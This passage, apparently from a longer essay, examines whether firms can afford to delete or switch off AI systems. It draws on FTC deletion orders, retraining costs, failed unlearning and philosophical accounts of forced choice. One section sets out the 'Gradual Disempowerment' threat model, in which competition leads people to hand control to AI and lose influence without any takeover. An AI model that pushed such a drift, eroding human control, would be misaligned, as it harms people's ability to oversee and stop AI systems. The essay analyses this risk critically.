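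Everalbum is a better test because, by the time it settled in January 2021, it had closed its photo app, Ever, and face recognition was its whole business. It had used photos from the app to develop face recognition, which it marketed to businesses, including police and military clients, as Sorenson notes in a Harvard law journal's digest. The company, by then trading as Paravision, said its latest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users. It therefore had a replacement on sale before it had to delete anything, and it stayed in business.

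The deletion may still have been expensive, since Paravision had to pay for the replacement, but the company was never without a product. The case shows that a firm can survive deleting its main model if it has time to build another.

In March 2022 the FTC extended these orders to children's privacy (Hutson and Winters, 2022, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*). WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected data through Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to delete any algorithms built with the data. WW had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2021, nearly all of it from adults, so Kurbo's algorithms can't have been central to its business. WW stayed in business and later closed Kurbo.

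The FTC alleged that Edmodo, an online classroom service, had used children's data for advertising. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States when it settled in May 2023, so the order would have affected its models only if it had resumed operating there. The FTC suspended the $6 million penalty because the company could not afford it.

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, settled in the same month. The FTC said that Ring had let staff watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had to delete videos it had obtained before 2018, along with anything derived from them, and pay $5.8 million. It kept selling cameras and subscriptions. Its models may have been important to the product, but the order covered only those based on videos at least five years old, and Ring had had plenty of time to collect newer videos.

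None of these firms had to delete a model that earned most of its revenue and that it could not quickly replace. The orders are therefore weak evidence about whether a firm could survive deleting one.

### Rite Aid and the cost of a ban

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, agreed in December 2023 to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers, especially women and people of colour. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them. The company sold medicines and groceries, and said it had stopped using facial recognition in its stores more than three years earlier, so the ban had little effect on its business.

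For a firm that depends on its algorithm, a ban could be far more expensive than deletion. Suppose the online shop trained its ranking partly on browsing records that it had no right to use. If it had to delete the model, it could remove those records, train a new ranking overnight and lose very little. A five-year ban on personalising its pages would cost it £60,000 a week, or £15.6 million in all. Deletion is irreversible, but the firm can still build a similar system from lawful data. Under a ban, it would keep its files but could not use them.

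### Why large models are harder to delete

A large language model learns from billions of documents, and each one slightly changes many of the numbers in the model's file, so an engineer cannot open the file and cut out one publisher's articles. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because it requires deleting the whole model however little the unlawful data contributed. Deletion could also rule out a rollback, since developers usually train older versions on many of the same documents and would probably have to delete those versions too.

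The developer must also find every copy of the model. Cloud companies may hold some, and customers may have adapted others for their own products. If the developer publishes the model's files, as DeepSeek does, it cannot make everyone who downloaded them delete them.

Retraining is the other large cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Sam Altman. After the Everalbum settlement, a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argued that large companies could rebuild their models in days or weeks, which may be true of a face recognition model but not of one like GPT-4.

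The deadline then matters a great deal. Suppose a replacement costs $200 million and takes 150 days to train, and the company earns $2 million a day that it could not earn without the model. With Everalbum's 90 days, it would be without a model for 60 days:

$200 million + 60 × $2 million = $320 million.

If the company had ten days to delete the model, as Cambridge Analytica did, it would go 140 days without a replacement, and the total cost would be $480 million. If it had 150 days, it would pay only the $200 million for training, or less if it had already planned to train a new model that year.

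Machine unlearning, which changes a model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data, might avoid most of this cost. One method splits the data into, say, ten parts and trains a separate model on each, so that the firm has to retrain only the models that used the unlawful data. But the firm must set this up in advance, and the combined models may be less capable than one trained on everything. Other methods adjust the finished model, which is cheaper but less reliable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models appeared to retain an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, which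 showed that much of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. In August 2026, Frazier and Lee were still discussing unlearning on the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws* as one possible alternative to deletion. A regulator that accepted it would need a much better test than questioning the model about the unlawful data.

### Deterrence and its side effects

Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who led the agency for part of 2021, was one of the main advocates of deletion. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes her comparing deletion to making a firm give up money it made by deceiving customers. She argued that a firm should not profit from unlawfully acquired data or from algorithms built with it. Earlier FTC orders had let firms keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. Slaughter hoped that losing both would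 persuade firms that collecting data illegally was not worth it.

Deletion is a practical deterrent because nobody has to put a price on lost privacy, but it works only if it costs the company enough. Suppose a company saves $2 million by using people's photos without permission and has a 20% chance of getting caught. An order would have to cost it more than $10 million ($2 million ÷ 0.2) to make the plan unprofitable. If the company could retrain on licensed photos for $3 million, deletion would not deter it. The company would also keep whatever the model earned before the order. A fine could make up the difference, but the Everalbum settlement did not include one.

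Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion is often a poor fit for the harm. According to Kaminski's review, Lee thinks regulators use one name for two remedies. When a firm has trained a model on unlawful data, deletion takes away what the firm gained. When a model harms people in use, as in the Rite Aid case, deletion works more like a product recall, and the origin of the data may not matter. Recalls usually start with milder options, such as a warning or a repair, whereas deletion removes the model's useful functions along with the harmful ones.

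Lee also objects that several companies often share responsibility for an AI system. Suppose a photo-app company unlawfully sells its users' pictures to a software company, which trains a model that 300 hospitals use to check patients' identities. Deleting the model would hurt the software company and the hospitals, while the photo-app company kept the money from the sale. Lee accepts that deletion may still be right if the offence is very serious or the possible harm very great.

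I find this objection most persuasive for large models that many other firms build on. Deleting a small model that its owner can replace in a week would harm few innocent users, but it is also a weak deterrent. The threat of deletion deters most when the model is expensive and widely used, but deleting it would also do the most damage to other people.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts consider how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the firm was, and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski replies that calculating the data's share of the value could be so difficult that it would undo one of the remedy's main advantages. A court could compare the accuracy of a model like Everalbum's early ones with that of a version trained without the users' photos, but the same comparison for a large language model might cost millions.

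### The FTC changes course

The FTC has become less willing to restrict AI products since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In July of that year, the White House told it to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December, the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

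The FTC's order against Rytr banned the company from offering a service for generating customer reviews, and the FTC's account of it does not mention deleting a model. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. With the ban set aside, Rytr could offer the service again. If the FTC cancelled its order against WW, however, WW would not get its deleted algorithms back.

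On 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid broke its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving nearly three million users' photos to another company. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he did not rule them out.

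Clarifai, which sells facial recognition, received the photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data.

The settlement did not order Clarifai to do either. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) names only OkCupid's owner and Match as defendants, forbids them to misrepresent their privacy practices, and does not require any deletion. Reuters describes the certification to the FTC as covering the data, and attributes the statement about the models to Trahan's office. So there is less evidence that Clarifai deleted its models than under an order like Everalbum's, which required a sworn statement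 about the models.

Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Models based on photos from 2014 may have been obsolete, in which case Clarifai lost almost nothing by deleting them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them still exist.

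The case also illustrates Lee's point about who bears the burden. The FTC accused OkCupid of deceiving its users, but OkCupid did not have to pay or delete anything. Clarifai gave up its models even though the FTC had not accused it of doing anything wrong.

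## Whether a power too costly to use is still a power

The argument from dependence assumes that a power is practical only if its holder can bear the consequences of using it. Evidence about revenue, connected systems and users shows how large those consequences would be, but not whether a firm that finds them too damaging lacks the power to switch off or roll back its system or merely prefers not to use it.

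### The view that the firm lacks nothing

On one view, a firm that chooses to keep a profitable system running still has the power to switch it off. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea to save his ship does so willingly, because he could have refused. A firm with a working switch likewise knows its options and chooses the one it prefers.

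This view has a good reason for ignoring cost. If a high cost removed a firm's power to switch off a system, the firm would lose that power by earning more from the system, and the richest firms could claim to have the least control. Managers could also make themselves unable to switch a system off by never building a fallback.

Suppose a government offered to cover all of a firm's losses from switching off its ranking system, and the firm switched it off the next morning. The money would not have changed the technology or anyone's rights, so the firm was apparently able to switch the system off before the offer.

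### Cohen on bad alternatives

The philosopher G. A. Cohen dealt with a similar problem in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Marxists hold that workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. Critics reply that they are not forced to, since they could beg, claim benefits or trust to luck. Cohen answered that circumstances can force people to do something even when alternatives remain, provided none of them is reasonable or acceptable.

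By this standard, Hobbes's man chose to throw his goods overboard and was also forced to, because his only alternative was to drown. So a firm's decision to keep its system running doesn't settle whether it had a real choice.

Cohen's standard also weakens the thought experiment about compensation. If a friend gives £200 to someone who cannot afford a £200 train ticket, that person gains an ability to travel that they lacked before. A government that covers a firm's losses may likewise be giving the firm a new ability to switch the system off.

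The worry about rich firms is easier to answer, because Cohen's standard depends on how bad the alternative is, not only on how much a person gives up. If switching off a system would cut a company's annual profit from £5 billion to £4 billion, the company would still be very rich. It has an acceptable alternative, so it cannot claim that its revenue forces it to continue.

### Three firms with the same switch

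Suppose three firms each have revenue of £100 million a year, costs of £90 million that they cannot cut quickly, and £15 million in the bank. Each has an identical, well-tested switch for its main algorithm. The firms differ only in how much revenue they would lose by using the switch.

| Revenue lost | Result for the year | How long the cash would last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £6 million profit | Indefinitely |
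| 40% | £30 million loss | 6 months |
| 100% | £90 million loss | 2 months |

On Hobbes's view, all three firms have the same power. On Cohen's view, the first firm has an acceptable alternative but is unwilling to take it. The third would have to close, so if closing is unacceptable, it is forced to keep the algorithm. The second has six months to cut its costs by a third, and whether it can depends on factors such as its leases and staffing needs.

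The two views differ much less on a short halt. Stopping the algorithm for a day would cost the third firm about £274,000, less than 2% of its cash. The firm therefore has the practical power to halt it for a day, but not to give it up permanently if it wants to stay in business.

That last condition matters because Cohen was writing about people, not firms. A worker without food starves, whereas when a firm closes, its staff need new jobs and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Whether closing the firm is acceptable depends on the harm the algorithm does. Few people would accept the threat of bankruptcy as a reason for a firm to keep selling its only product if that product poisoned customers.

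Calling the result of stopping an algorithm "bearable" can mean that the firm would survive it, or that it would be fair to ask the firm to accept it. Accountants can estimate whether the firm would survive, but fairness is a moral judgment. A regulator could therefore be right to order a firm to stop its algorithm even while agreeing that the firm would not survive.

Hobbes's view is more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible, because it keeps attention on the people who can turn the system off. But it doesn't distinguish the first firm from the third, so it can't help anyone predict which of them will stop when asked. Cohen's standard can help with that prediction, as long as nobody assumes that a "forced" firm is also excused.

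### Competition

A firm may be able to afford to switch off a revenue-critical algorithm only if its rivals do the same. Suppose two social networks each earn £100 million a year with ranked feeds. If both gave up ranking, each would earn £97 million, because users would have nowhere better to go. If only one gave it up, it would earn £80 million and its rival £115 million.

On revenue alone, both networks would keep ranking, and competition would have little effect on that decision. A network that stopped would be £3 million worse off even if its rival were guaranteed to stop too. Competition matters only if a firm would accept that loss but not the larger loss from stopping alone.

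Suppose each network's managers value ending the harm from its own feed at £10 million a year. The table adds that amount to the revenue of any network that stops.

| | B keeps ranking | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps ranking** | A: 100, B: 100 | A: 115, B: 90 |
| **A stops** | A: 90, B: 115 | A: 107, B: 107 |

If B keeps ranking, A does better by keeping it too (100 against 90). If B stops, A still does better by keeping it (115 against 107). B is in the same position, so both keep ranking and end up with 100, although each would get 107 if both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

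Cohen imagined the reverse situation, in which ten people are locked in a room with one key. Any one of them can use it to leave, but the door then shuts for good on the others. The two networks could easily stop together, but each has a strong reason not to stop alone.

The table is limited evidence that a network can't stop. A network that stopped alone would still have £80 million of revenue, and it might well survive on that. In that case, its managers would be able to stop, and competition would only explain why they are unwilling to.

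The two networks also make this choice repeatedly. If both have stopped ranking and A resumes, A gains £8 million in the first year. But if B then resumes too, A is £7 million worse off in every later year than if it had held off. Two patient firms that can observe each other's feeds might therefore both stop ranking without a law requiring it. This would be much harder with ten firms, or if a new network could enter the market at any time. An explicit agreement between rivals to make their products less attractive might also break competition law.

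A government could solve the problem more reliably by fining each network more than £10 million a year for keeping the ranked feed. Each network would then do better by dropping the feed, whatever the other did.

### Duties to shareholders

US courts usually give managers wide discretion, although managers sometimes say the law obliges them to maximise profit. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess an honest and informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

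*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois case from 1968, shows how much freedom courts can give directors to forgo revenue. The Chicago Cubs baseball team was losing money, and it was the only major league team that did not play night games at home. A shareholder sued to make it install lights. The club's president, Philip Wrigley, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court refused to intervene because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. A social network could probably defend a less profitable feed on the same grounds.

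The law limits managers' freedom to give up profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that directors of an ordinary company cannot openly adopt a policy of not seeking value for shareholders. It ruled against the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, who had tried to protect its community spirit from a minority shareholder. But managers who withdraw a harmful algorithm can nearly always point to a benefit for the company, such as fewer lawsuits or a better reputation, so the ruling restricts the reasons they give more than what they do.

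The law can also push managers to switch a system off. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors for having no system to oversee food safety (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Directors who ignored signs that an algorithm was endangering people might face a similar claim.

Most of the pressure comes from shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote the directors out. Executives also lose money when the share price falls, because companies pay them partly in shares. This pressure varies a lot between firms. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders could not remove him for accepting lower profits. At a company owned by many small shareholders, a chief executive who did the same might lose the job within a few months.

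### Control that comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harm to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst effect of cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

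Suppose the online shop could withdraw a new ranking in its first month for £10,000, and the cost rises by 15% a month as other teams build on the ranking's scores. After three years, withdrawal would cost about £1.5 million (10,000 × 1.15³⁶). If evidence of harm takes three years to appear, the shop will not have it while withdrawal is still cheap.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct later, because he did not think better prediction would solve this problem. If the shop limited access to the scores and kept its bestseller list working, so that the cost of withdrawal rose by only 5% a month, it would be about £58,000 after three years.

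A firm that could have kept a fallback but didn't may now be unable to do without its algorithm, and still be to blame for becoming dependent on it. Similarly, a driver who is too drunk to brake cannot stop the car, but is still responsible because staying sober was easy.

Neither half of Collingridge's dilemma holds in every case. Facebook's staff and OpenAI's testers had some evidence of harm fairly early, so ignorance does not fully explain what their companies did. Withdrawal can also become easier with time, as it did when most GPT-4o users moved to newer models before OpenAI retired it for the second time. The dilemma fits best where more systems come to depend on the technology and no substitute appears.

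### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from competition to whole societies. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both have to offer something in return.

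AI could remove much of that need by doing the same work more cheaply. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and would have to hand those decisions to AI or lose business. If wages shrank, workers would lose the power to strike and much of their power as consumers, and governments would depend less on taxing them. The state would be changing in the same way as the economy, so people might not be able to rely on it to restrain the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could permanently lose most of their influence without any AI system seizing control.

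Off switches would not help much in this scenario, because everyone who held one would have a reason not to use it. Over decades, a retailer might keep the legal right to stop its pricing algorithm while the staff who could set prices retired and its rivals automated everything else, with no single decision that looked like giving up control.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the forum LessWrong that the paper's scenario seems implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. He is more worried that a few people will use AI to gain far more power than everyone else.

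Obedient AI would help owners notice what was happening, but it would not by itself change the incentives in the payoff table. A perfectly loyal AI system would tell network A to keep ranking, because that leaves A better off whatever B does. Loyal systems could still make it easier for A and B to negotiate a joint stop and check that the other was keeping to it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would make cooperation easier faster than it intensified competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from history and economic reasoning and does not measure either effect.

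If a firm never uses its off switch, that might be because nobody can afford to, or because the people who could use it are making money from the system. Shareholders in a streaming service gain a great deal from keeping its recommender on, while the recommender itself has no desire to stay on and gains nothing from it.

One way to tell the accounts apart is to look at what happens when a system stops serving its owners. Zillow closed its home-buying business when the losses grew, although it brought in most of the company's revenue, and Meta changed its feeds when a Dutch court ordered it to. Both times, the people in charge could act once they had a strong enough reason, which suggests they had held the power all along. Better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues would be a firm whose owners and managers all wanted to stop a system but kept it running because of their rivals. Even then,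 the power would belong to no one, rather than to the algorithm, because no one could change the outcome alone.

### Anthropic slows down

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seemed to act against the payoff table's prediction. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

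*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

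AI companies had given several reasons not to act alone. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down by itself. Anthropic had also dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. Fudan University's summary of a report on a possible pause adds that a developer that paused alone would fall behind commercially.

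But these steps probably cost Anthropic much less than stopping a system in use would. It kept selling its existing models and continued its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the postponement. The figure measures progress, not money, but it suggests that Anthropic gave up little of its lead.

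Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion a week from its current models and expects the next one to add $100 million a week. Launching the new model six weeks late would cost the company $600 million, but it wouldn't disrupt any customers' products, since none have been built on that model yet. Withdrawing the current models for six weeks would cost $6 billion, and customers who have built products on them would have to find a replacement at once. A personal blog post from June, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), made a similar point more cynically, saying that a pause in development is convenient for a company whose revenue would continue.

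The delay could cost more than this if customers switched to a rival's newer model and stayed with it. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the same weekend and may also have raised the price.

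The US government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from customers. On 12 June it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate, but the company was evidently able to obey it. The models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them, and an order to withdraw every Claude model would have been a much harder test.

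Critics think Anthropic could do far more. One of its other steps is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 near a cliff in thick fog. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages its rivals to race. If that is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for the competition that makes stopping expensive.

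Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines a claim about ability with one about preference. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The first reason depends on what rivals would do, but all three are reasons why stopping would be a mistake, not evidence that a single company could not stop its own work. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which assumes that the company is able to stop.
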